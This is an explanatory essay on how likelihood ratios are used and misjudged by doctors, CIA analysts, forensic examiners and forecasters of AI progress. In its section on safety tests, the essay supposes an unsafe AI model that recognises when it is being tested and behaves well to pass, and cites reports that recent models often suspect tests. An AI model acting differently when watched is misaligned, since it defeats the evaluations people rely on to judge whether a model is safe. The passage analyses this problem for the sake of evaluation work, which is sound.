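Doctors in the Leeds trial did get regular feedback, and their performance improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 that the share of diseased appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and that surgeons performed far fewer unnecessary operations. After the trial ended, both rates moved back towards their earlier levels. The researchers suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from having to describe each case precisely for the computer.

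Later projects had similar results. In *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977), doctors in Leeds used a structured form and received regular feedback, and their accuracy for conditions that needed a surgeon rose from 40% to 61%. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), a study of 16,737 patients at eight centres, the accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3% after the centres introduced the program.

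Sutton (1989) argued in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* that much of this improvement came from the forms and some from the feedback. He thought many of the trials were badly designed and that the program was less accurate than clinicians. The studies can't show how much the feedback contributed, because the hospitals introduced it together with other changes. The studies also measured correct diagnoses, so they don't show whether doctors learned more accurate likelihood ratios. The decline after the Leeds trial suggests that much of the doctors' improvement depended on continuing support.

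A 2019 randomised trial, *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods Using Learning by Concept*, tested feedback on probabilities. Of 61 medical students, 22 learned the principles of revising a probability, 20 practised on examples and 19 received neither kind of teaching. According to the trial's entry on MedPath, a registry, the practice group worked through 30 short cases, ten for each of three conditions. They gave a probability before and after each test result, then saw how their revision compared with the calculated one. When the researchers tested everyone within 72 hours, the students who had learned the principles came closer to the correct probabilities than either of the other groups.

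Telling doctors a test's likelihood ratio instead of its sensitivity and specificity has had mixed results. Whiting and colleagues counted three studies in which it made doctors' final probability estimates more accurate and three in which it made them less accurate. Showing the strength of the evidence as a picture seemed to help. One version used a row of five circles, with more of them black when the result was stronger evidence.

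### Do questionnaires understate doctors' skill?

Doctors may be better at diagnosis than at answering questions about it. One participant in Morgan and colleagues' study objected that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". Experienced doctors often recognise familiar patterns of symptoms, which written cases can remove. Researchers who use written cases often break the usual links between symptoms on purpose, so that they can measure each symptom's effect separately (Brunswik Society, 2022).

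Written questions can also describe the evidence too crudely. Morgan and colleagues described each result only as positive or negative, but a mammogram that shows a mass with spiky edges is much stronger evidence of cancer than one that shows a smooth lump. A practitioner who pictured the spiky mass would have been right to use a higher likelihood ratio than the average for all positive mammograms. Many participants worked at teaching hospitals, where patients are often sicker, so their priors may have suited the patients they usually see.

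AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* quotes a critic, Larson, who argued that treatment decisions matter more than calculated probabilities and wrongly said that the researchers had not asked about them. When asked, 72.5% of the practitioners said they would still prescribe antibiotics after a negative chest X-ray, and 78.1% said they would treat the patient for heart disease after a positive stress test. Larson's argument about treatment is still somewhat persuasive for the X-ray, because a doctor might reasonably give antibiotics to someone with a 15% chance of pneumonia. A doctor who would do so and answers 50% may mean little more than "I would treat this patient". Treating most people with a positive stress test is harder to defend, because at most 11% of them have the disease.

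Doctors can also make the right diagnosis even if their probabilities are inaccurate, as long as they consider the correct disease the most likely. This is probably why the senior doctors in Leeds were right about four times in five, although the program did worse when it used clinicians' estimates. But a colleague who uses a doctor's likelihood ratio needs the number itself to be accurate.

There is also some evidence from hospital work that doctors judge probabilities poorly. Hasman describes a study of trainee doctors who treated fractures in an accident and emergency department. They were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct.

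## How well do intelligence analysts and forensic examiners judge evidence?

An intelligence analyst who reads that troops are moving towards a border has no known false-alarm rate to consult, unlike a doctor interpreting a test, and may see only a few comparable crises in a career. In several trials between 1967 and 1976, the CIA nevertheless asked analysts to put numbers on this kind of evidence, then combined the numbers using Bayes' theorem. The method resembled Edwards's PIP system but used real evidence.

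### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

*A Theorem for Prediction* (1967), by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, describes an early trial covering the months before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The two hypotheses were that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba and that it would send only other military aid. The starting odds, for January 1962, were 10 to 1 against missiles. Each piece of evidence then received a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating, the probability that the evidence was accurate.

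For instance, a Cuban had reportedly described NATO as a belt of bases around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be the buckle. This report got a ratio of 1.5 in favour of missiles and a reliability of 50%. Signs of friction between Cuba and Moscow got a ratio of 1.2 against missiles and a reliability of 80%. To allow for invented reports, the model raised each ratio to the power of its reliability. This reduced them to 1.22 for missiles and 1.16 against, so together they hardly changed the odds.

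This rule works for weak evidence but not for strong. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely, half the reports of some event are invented, and invented reports are equally common under both hypotheses. If the event has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a report of it should have a ratio of 1.22, which is what the rule gives. If the event has a ratio of 100, a report of it should have a ratio of only about 2.9, but the rule gives 10.

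By mid-September 1962, the calculated odds were 3 to 1 against missiles, which agreed with the official estimate at the time. By the end of the first week of October they were even. The evidence since January had multiplied the odds in favour of missiles by 10. Starting odds of 2 to 1 against missiles would have become 5 to 1 in favour, and starting odds of 100 to 1 against would have become 10 to 1 against. Zlotnick thought that with so few items, the best an analyst could do might be to say how far the evidence had shifted the odds. But whoever chose the ratios in 1967 already knew about the missiles, and this may have influenced the choice, since Fischhoff's students could not ignore a known outcome even when he told them to.

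### A war that did not happen

In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk describes how six senior analysts from different CIA offices followed the question through September. They started with probabilities of 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

Each week, the analysts listed the events that had influenced their opinions, which could include things that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reserves. Their suggestions went into a master list, with duplicates merged. Each analyst then judged how probable each event was if the Soviet Union was going to attack and if it was not. Some disagreed about whether an event had happened, so they gave a probability for that too. A modified version of Bayes' theorem turned these numbers into a new probability of war, which became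 the prior for the following week. The analysts also stated a probability of war directly.

For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability was always lower than the one they stated. Since no attack came, the calculation did better. It did worse for the sixth, who had started at 85%, because it always gave a higher probability than he did.

This was only one case, and any method that lowered people's estimates of war would have looked good in it. Fisk did not conclude that the Bayesian method forecast better. His article also describes the hypothesis variously as a strike on China's nuclear capabilities, a major offensive and a nuclear attack. Analysts with different attacks in mind could reasonably have given different ratios.

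Fisk saw more value in the record of each person's judgments. Before the trial, analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. The ratings showed that one analyst considered the Soviet premier's visit to Peking irrelevant, while another considered it strong evidence against war, though they couldn't show who was right.

### Regular reports on the Middle East

From 1974, the CIA's Office of Political Research used a similar method in regular reports on possible wars, including one between Israel and its neighbours. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives a simplified example. Israel's finance minister describes the country's economic situation as one of war and scarcity. An analyst thinks there is a 99% chance of such a statement if Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days, and an 80% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is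 1.24, which raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%.

Hardly anyone would believe there was an 80% chance of the minister making that exact remark. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, as with the cake in Edwards's simulation, but high percentages restrict that ratio. If the analyst gives the remark an 80% chance under the hypothesis of no attack, the ratio in favour of an attack can't be higher than 1.25, whatever chance the analyst gives the remark under the hypothesis of an attack. If that second chance is low, the ratio against an attack could still be very large.

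The calculated probabilities moved away from 50% faster and further than the analysts' own opinions did. This unsettled the analysts at first, but Schweitzer reports that most later agreed with the results. The calculations also moved towards a high probability of peace earlier than the analysts' intuition would have. None of the hypothesized attacks happened during the periods the reports covered, so nobody learned whether the method would have warned of one.

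Zlotnick had expected this difficulty, pointing out in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that the status quo continues in most weeks and that researchers can't choose in advance the crises that will surprise everyone. A fair comparison would need a great many trials to include enough surprises.

### Why real reports are hard to rate

Schweitzer let the analysts submit any evidence they thought relevant, and found that their choices overlapped surprisingly little. These differences matter because weak items can have a large combined effect. Ten independent items as weak as the finance minister's remark would raise the probability of an attack from 10% to 48%. News reports tend to cover events rather than their absence. To correct for this, Schweitzer sometimes added an item for which the analysts judged how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only these events would occur.

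Multiple reports of the same event create the opposite problem, because an analyst may count the event more than once. Before 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. An analyst who treated 200 reports as independent and gave each a ratio of only 1.1 would have multiplied the odds by about 190 million. Zlotnick therefore rated events instead of reports, and let the number of reports affect only the reliability rating.

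But analysts who thought it absurd that the Soviet Union would send missiles to Cuba would also doubt a refugee who claimed to have seen them, so the refugee's report could do little to change their minds. Zlotnick proposed that analysts set aside whether such reports were true and ask how much more likely they were to appear if missiles were on the way than if they weren't. The same question helps analysts deal with deception. Soviet leaders said publicly in 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. They would probably have said so whether or not they were sending missiles, so the statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

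Evidence can also become outdated, because governments change their minds and "an attack within the next 30 days" refers to a different 30 days each time someone asks. Schweitzer's team recalculated from the analysts' starting probabilities using only evidence from a fixed recent period. They also updated the starting probabilities from time to time, which can count evidence twice if an analyst's new starting probability already reflects evidence that is still in the calculation.

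The same kind of evidence can become weaker as a crisis develops. Zlotnick discusses a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. Suppose the troop movements have a 90% chance of happening before an invasion, an 80% chance if the large country only wants to apply pressure, and a 5% chance if it wants neither. If there is initially a 10% chance that a country not planning to invade wants to apply pressure, the movements have a likelihood ratio of 7.2 in favour of invasion. Once weeks of threats have raised that chance to 95%, the ratio is only 1.2. An analyst at that point could correctly treat the movements as almost no evidence of invasion, even if they look like an obvious warning in hindsight.

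Some evidence influences the outcome instead of revealing it. In 1962, President Kennedy warned that the United States would take a grave view of missiles in Cuba. An analyst could treat the warning as evidence for missiles, since Kennedy was more likely to give it if they were coming. But the warning might also have deterred the Soviet Union. Zlotnick found that analysts did better when they imagined even odds before the warning and asked what the odds should be afterward. Their answer gives a usable likelihood ratio, but it requires them to judge the hypotheses directly, which estimating likelihood ratios was supposed to avoid.

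A few analysts also chose their ratings to reach the total they wanted. Schweitzer says this was rare and happened when the reports showed analysts' names beside their calculated probabilities. His team removed the names and gave the analysts a separate chart for their personal hunches, which almost entirely stopped the practice.

### Later experiments on analysts' reasoning

*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) tested 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school before and after a short lesson on natural-frequency trees. In one problem, a person was equally likely to belong to Group A or Group B and had an attribute found in 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B. The correct probabilities are 95% for A and 5% for B. Someone who confuses the probability of the attribute given the group with the probability of the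 group given the attribute will answer 42% and 2%, which add up to 44% instead of 100%.

Before the lesson, 54% of the trainees gave pairs of probabilities that added up to 100% in all eight problems, and afterwards 83% did. (These figures leave out three trainees who mostly answered 50%.) The trainees also had to say which group each person belonged to. At first 53% always chose the group they had just rated more probable, compared with 83% after the lesson. There was no control group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The problems supplied the likelihoods, so trainees didn't have to judge how strong the evidence was. Trainees on more advanced courses were no more accurate.

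Analysts also learn a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which they fill in a table rating how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis. They then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts. Participants judged whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists, using a background check and claims from two informants. Beforehand, they estimated how likely a claim was to be true at each of several reliability ratings. The researchers could then calculate the answer that followed from each participant's own estimates.

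Suppose a background check gives a 75% chance that the suspect is a street artist. An informant who is right 55% of the time agrees, but a second informant, who is right 95% of the time, says the suspect is in a gang. The odds that the suspect is in a gang are then 1/3 × 45/55 × 95/5, or about 5.2, a probability of 84%.

The participants' own numbers implied probabilities that were, on average, 33 percentage points away from 50%, but the probabilities they gave were only 13 points away. ACH made no difference to this conservatism. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers handled extreme answers. Nearly a third of participants used 0% or 100% at least once, and the researchers changed these to 0.01% and 99.99%. A claim rated 99.99% has a ratio of 9,999, though the participant may have meant only that it was very reliable.

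Participants who used ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence, a form of pseudodiagnosticity. When they thought a claim was equally likely to be true or false, their ratings still favoured the hypothesis it named, about 30% as strongly as when they were certain the claim was true. Such a claim should not favour either hypothesis. The control group gave no such ratings, so ACH may not have caused this error. When cases had the same structure but the roles reversed, answers differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without, and the gap between the two groups was just short of statistical significance.

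Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment in which intelligence analysts who used ACH were less coherent and slightly less accurate than analysts who used no special technique. The layout of the ACH table may be part of the problem. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested 161 people in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*. A table with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns reduced the tendency to favour evidence for a preferred hypothesis, but an ACH-style table did not.

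### Handwriting examiners

Forensic examiners usually have a narrower question, such as whether the same person wrote two documents. Many forensic scientists now want them to answer it with a likelihood ratio for one writer against two. DNA examiners can calculate this ratio from data, but handwriting examiners may have to rely on their experience of how common each feature is.

For example, 2.1% of people write a lower-case "z" in two strokes, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Who kidnapped Charles Lindbergh, Jr?*. If a suspect always writes it this way, finding it in a disputed document has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.021, or about 48.

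*What do the experts know?* (Martire, Growns and Navarro, 2018) asked 18 handwriting experts and 77 novices what percentage of American adults had each of 60 such features. The correct answers came from a new survey of American handwriting, and the researchers ran the test just before the survey's results became public. The last row is a rough calculation for comparison.

| Group | Average error, in percentage points |
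|---|---|
| Experts in the United States | 20 |
| Experts elsewhere | 22 |
| Novices elsewhere | 24 |
| Novices in the United States | 28 |
| Someone who always answers 50% | About 30 |

The experts were only slightly better than the novices. Their average error of 21 percentage points matters most for rare features, which are the strongest evidence. Someone who thought that 23% of people wrote a two-stroke "z" would give it a likelihood ratio of 4.3 instead of 48. The same error on a feature that half of people have would change the ratio only from 2 to 1.4. Martire and colleagues found that suitably combining several experts' estimates could make them considerably more accurate.

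To give a good likelihood ratio, an examiner who knew exactly how common each handwriting feature is would still have to judge how much one person's writing varies and which features tend to occur together.

Experts may still be good at recognising when the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes a study in which people tried to distinguish genuine from disguised handwriting. Professional examiners were right 73% of the time, wrong 4% and undecided the rest of the time. Novices were right more often (80%) but also wrong more often (12%). The examiners' lower error rate could be due to skill or just caution, since novices might also make fewer mistakes if they were told to answer only when very confident.

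### Face examiners and the words they use

Examiners who compare photographs of faces usually describe the strength of evidence in words. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) compared these words with how examiners performed in tests where the researchers knew the answers (*Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*).

In one test, 57 examiners judged 20 pairs of photographs. They chose "strong support" for the claim that a pair showed the same person in 158 of 684 judgments when this was true (23%) and in 4 of 456 when it was false (0.9%). A verdict of "strong support" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 26. This figure is uncertain because it depends on only four mistakes, but it is far below the 1,000 to 10,000 that "strong support" means on one British scale.

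Aggadi and colleagues used a more elaborate model that gives each pair of photographs its own ratio, based on all the examiners' answers. These are some of the results from a European test in 2022, where each phrase corresponded to a range of likelihood ratios:

| Pair | Calculated likelihood ratio | Examiners whose wording implied a higher ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 6 | 1.5 | 65% |
| Trial 8 | 2.8 | 57% |
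| Trial 2 | 10 | 78% |
| Trial 16 | 50 | 93% |

For Trial 2, the examiners' typical answer fell in a category meant for ratios of 100 to 10,000. The highest ratio the researchers calculated for any pair was 506, and that was in a different test.

These figures don't prove that an examiner in a particular case has exaggerated. Some of the tests deliberately used difficult photographs, and the model pools the answers of many examiners, who may differ in skill. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* raises a deeper objection, that a ratio based on test results measures how good examiners' verdicts are in general and ignores the features in the case. Two photographs that share a very unusual scar could deserve a much higher ratio than most pairs that receive the same verdict. But an examiner who claims a ratio in the thousands still needs evidence for it, which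 these tests don't provide.

### What a listener makes of the ratio

Words can mislead a jury even if the examiner judges the evidence well. The British scale requires a ratio of at least 1,000 for "strong support", but a statistical scale that Aggadi and colleagues cite calls a ratio of 30 to 100 "very strong evidence". A juror used to the second scale would greatly underestimate what an examiner using the first meant. The format of a number can also change how strong it seems. Medical students, for example, rated the same test more highly when they saw a likelihood ratio.

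Jurors might also discount a large ratio, as people discount strong evidence in the chip experiments. With an evidence weight of 0.38, a juror would treat a stated ratio of 10,000 as about 33. This discount would happen to correct much of the exaggeration in the face tests, but it would also understate a DNA match for which a ratio of 10,000 was correct.

A listener must still combine the likelihood ratio with the other evidence. Suppose a photograph comparison has a ratio of 50, but before the comparison, 1,000 people, including the suspect, were equally likely to be the person on camera. The odds that it was the suspect are then 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. A juror who hears "strong support" and thinks the suspect is probably guilty has neglected the base rate.

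### Do they ever learn the truth?

Analysts usually find out whether an attack happened, which lets researchers score their final probabilities. Mandel cites a study that found strategic intelligence forecasts to be quite accurate. But an analyst can make good forecasts without judging individual reports well, for example by knowing how rarely governments start wars. To learn the likelihood ratio for a troop movement, the analyst would also need to count similar movements that were not followed by an attack.

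Forensic examiners often get even less feedback from their cases than intelligence analysts do. A conviction doesn't prove that the examiner was right, and the examiner's own testimony may have helped to produce it. However, researchers can give examiners as many pairs of faces or documents as they like, with known answers, and count how often each verdict is wrong. They can't do this with analysts' judgments about whether a war is imminent.

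Some intelligence work allows such checks. Schweitzer describes analysts who identified military units from photographs. They might judge that a group of ten tanks had a 90% chance of appearing in a motorised rifle battalion and a 10% chance in an infantry unit, a likelihood ratio of 9. The probabilities were at first experts' guesses, which analysts later supplemented with a study of units whose identity they already knew.

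## Can forecasters give reliable likelihood ratios for evidence about AI risk?

People who forecast AI risk have even fewer past cases to count than an analyst who has seen a few crises. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale they worry about, so nobody knows how often any warning sign comes before one. Forecasters also start from very different probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Moving from the first figure to the second would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

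### The case for exchanging ratios

Salamon and Rayhawk advise people to share likelihood ratios instead of final beliefs. This seems well suited to the debate about AI risk, because people who start with very different beliefs can still agree on how strong a piece of evidence is. If one forecaster gives a new report a ratio of 3 in favour of the risk and another gives it a ratio of 1, they have a specific disagreement to discuss.

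Likelihood ratios could also help when the evidence is secret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can't weigh that evidence themselves, and if they adopt METR's conclusion, they also adopt its priors. If METR gave a likelihood ratio for the hidden evidence, readers could use it to update their own priors. But METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it might have given very different ratios.

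A listener usually learns more from public evidence than from someone else's likelihood ratio for it. Ratios are mainly useful because explaining everything behind an opinion takes too long. A listener given only a ratio also can't tell how much of the evidence behind it they already know. *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation* suggests quoting a ratio only for evidence that is new to the listener. This is hard with AI because many arguments about its progress rely on the same few benchmarks and data from the same few companies.

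A more basic objection is that choosing a likelihood ratio may be the least important part of updating on evidence. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* questions the habit of explaining changes of mind with probabilities and likelihood ratios. As its title suggests, people first need to understand what each hypothesis predicts.

Some forecasters used METR's report to predict both AI that can replace the best human AI researchers and AI that beats top experts at virtually every task. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that the report is evidence only about the first step. Many people who expect slow progress think the second step will be the difficult one, perhaps because AI will lack data from fields outside AI research.

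Suppose two people agree that the report should raise the chance of the first step by the end of 2027 from 20% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 6. One thinks the second step would follow by then with a probability of 30%, and the other says 80%. Multiplying the two steps together gives these results:

| Chance of the second step, given the first | Chance of both before the report | Chance of both after it | Ratio for both |
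|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 18% | 3.4 |
| 80% | 16% | 48% | 4.8 |

They disagree about something METR did not study, but if they exchanged only the ratios in the last column, they would seem to disagree about the report. The term "AI catastrophe" creates the same problem on a larger scale, because it can mean anything from a deadly cyberattack to human extinction, and each would make different evidence likely.

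### What is a passed safety test worth?

Suppose a developer tests whether a model will misuse a password left where the model can find it. A safe model passes 98% of the time and an unsafe one 50% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 98/50, or about 2, in favour of safety. If the model had a 10% chance of being unsafe before the test, it has a 5.4% chance after passing.

An unsafe model may behave better if it suspects a test. In 2026, both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models often do suspect one. If an unsafe model that suspects a test passes 95% of the time, the ratio falls to 98/95, or about 1.03, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls only from 10% to 9.7%. The developer sees the same result in both cases. The next table shows what happens if unsafe models suspect the test only some of the time:

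| How often unsafe models suspect the test | How often they pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 1.96 |
| 60% | 77% | 1.27 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 1.08 |
| Always | 95% | 1.03 |

A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, however often unsafe models suspect the test. If they never suspect it, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 50/2, or 25, in favour of the model being unsafe. If they always suspect it, the ratio is still 2.5.

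Running more tests may not help much. If ten tests were independent, each with a ratio of 1.27, passing them all would have a combined ratio of about 11. But an unsafe model might have a 60% chance of recognising all ten tests and otherwise recognise none. It would then pass all ten about 36% of the time, compared with 82% for a safe model, and the combined ratio would be only 2.3. Almost all the unsafe models that pass would be ones that recognise the tests, so an eleventh test of the same kind would add very little.

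The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can look up the 95% or the 60%. To count how often unsafe models pass, researchers need models they already know are unsafe. They could train some to misbehave on purpose, but those might not resemble a model that became unsafe by accident. Two experts could therefore agree on everything they observed, and one could still give a pass a likelihood ratio of 2 while the other gives it 1.03.

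### Speed-ups that staff report

The weight of evidence about the pace of AI research also depends on how the evidence arose. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. To assign these findings a likelihood ratio, a forecaster must estimate how probable they would be if AI were contributing much less.

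Tadepalli offers one way they could arise. Anthropic may have greatly increased the computing power it uses for experiments, which METR did not rule out as an important cause. He cites a model in which doubling that computing power relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He also thinks such an increase is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. On this account, though, AI's help is part of the reason for the increase.

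He is also suspicious of informal polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. The reported speed-up reached 12 times in October 2026. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and others had used them to show that AI could explain the whole acceleration. He now calculates that even a speed-up of 7 times would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models.

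OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times, far below the 12 times that some people report. The two figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's researchers compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. But the gap is so large that the wording of the question probably explains some of it. Tadepalli suspects that people who say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to say the equivalent, "1,100% more productive".

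If staff would report a large speed-up from AI after a few very good days, that poll result is quite likely whether or not AI has transformed their work overall, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A forecaster who considers only how well the result fits a large overall speed-up will miss this.

### What did the published updates record?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes unusually detailed forecasts and revises them regularly. It made a large revision in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason.

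In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Because of this record, they don't have to rely on memory for their priors. But the summary of the November post gives no likelihood ratio for METR's report, and it compares a probability for "before 2029" with one for 2027. Calculating an implied ratio requires both probabilities for the same date. For someone who now gives a 60% chance of arrival before 2028, the implied ratio is 6 if they said 20% in August, 3.5 if they said 30% and 2.25 if they said 40%. That ratio covers everything the person learned in those three months, including METR's report.

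The project came closer to an advance ratio with its computer model, which simulates many possible courses of AI progress. With the August settings, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, which is the figure the project derived from METR's estimates. That 4% is not a likelihood ratio, since an observation can be improbable under every hypothesis. However, a model of this kind does contain a ratio. These invented numbers show how to find it:

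| | Reaches the milestone before 2028 | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated courses | 300 | 700 |
| Those with a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November | 32 | 4 |

The speed-up occurs in 10.7% of the courses on the left and 0.57% of those on the right, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 19. Keeping only the 36 courses that match the observation raises the probability of the milestone from 30% to 89%. Lifland and colleagues filtered their model in a similar way. They had fixed the model's settings before METR published, so they could not have chosen those settings to reach a particular answer.

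Lifland and colleagues still had to choose what to filter on. When they kept only the courses that matched the speed-up in November, the median date for the milestone was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the remaining courses were accelerating less sharply. An observation that a model gave less than a 4% chance is also a reason to doubt the model, and a likelihood ratio from the model is only as reliable as the model itself. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model, without reaching strong conclusions. Their final forecasts also drew on several other methods. At least two of those methods used staff's own reports of how much AI had sped them up, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had used separate evidence.

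Other updates give less information about likelihood ratios. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), in the magazine Defense One, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If both dates are medians, the group's probability of arrival by 2028 rose to about 50%, but we can't tell from the old date what it was before. A rise from 20% would imply a likelihood ratio of 4, and a rise from 35% a ratio of about 1.9. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, and the project gave four reasons but no ratio for any of them.

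Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) thinks METR's report justifies a "strong" update towards the early automation of AI research, and a "moderate" one towards progress then accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Separating these hypotheses is more useful than giving a single new date. But people can interpret words like "strong" and "moderate" very differently, as the face examiners' scales showed. One reader might take "strong" to mean a likelihood ratio of 3 and another 30.

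### Did anyone say what they expected?

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the November updates but thinks that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, so he asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say.

Someone who already expected METR to find a large speed-up should have barely changed their forecast when it did. If they changed it a lot, they were probably reacting to months of earlier news, so the change wouldn't give the likelihood ratio for METR's result alone.

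A forecaster who answers Mowshowitz's question in advance also has to say what the opposite result would mean. Suppose a person gives early automation a 20% chance, and would raise this to 50% if METR reported rapid acceleration. If they think such a report has a 30% chance, then any other report must lower their probability to about 7% on average. Otherwise, the probability they expect to hold after the report would differ from the 20% they hold now.

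Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and evidence pointing the other way was available in the same month. He mentions that Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals, although many people had expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the tasks AI could complete according to benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as those it completed in practice at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so some gap is likely whether or not superintelligence is near. Naam's finding that the gap grew between June and October is probably better evidence against a rapid takeoff than the gap itself.

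An earlier update, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), did count a missing event. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, and when it didn't happen, he lowered his chance of full automation of AI research before 2028. Such evidence can be weak. Suppose unusually fast progress had a 30% chance if automation was coming before 2028 and a 5% chance otherwise. Its absence would then have a likelihood ratio of 70/95, or 0.74, whereas its occurrence would have had a ratio of 6. The post also lists evidence that pushed the other way, but describes it only in words.

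### How forecasters update

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked one question in mid-2025 and again nine months later, so panellists' earlier forecasts were on record and nobody had to recall them. Panellists gave probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

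Individual forecasters disagreed more than these averages suggest. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimates by more than a point and 11% lowered them by more than a point. They had lived through the same nine months of AI news, but some may have noticed different events, and some may have just answered differently on a different day. The panel's figures don't include a ratio for any particular event, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart.

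Forecast accuracy is easier to measure. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task the best AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length here means the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A forecaster at the AI blog Planned Obsolescence made predictions for 2026 in mid-January and by February thought the ones about software were much too cautious.

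Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders and the AI Futures Project's scenario were slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on what they could measure ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

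Recorded forecasts like these can yield a likelihood ratio without anyone having to state one. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The outcome was therefore 3.7 times as probable on the experts' view of AI progress as on the superforecasters', although both groups thought it unlikely. The comparison is fair because both groups made their forecasts before the event. But the ratio concerns how fast AI improves, and it would be a mistake to apply it to their views on extinction.

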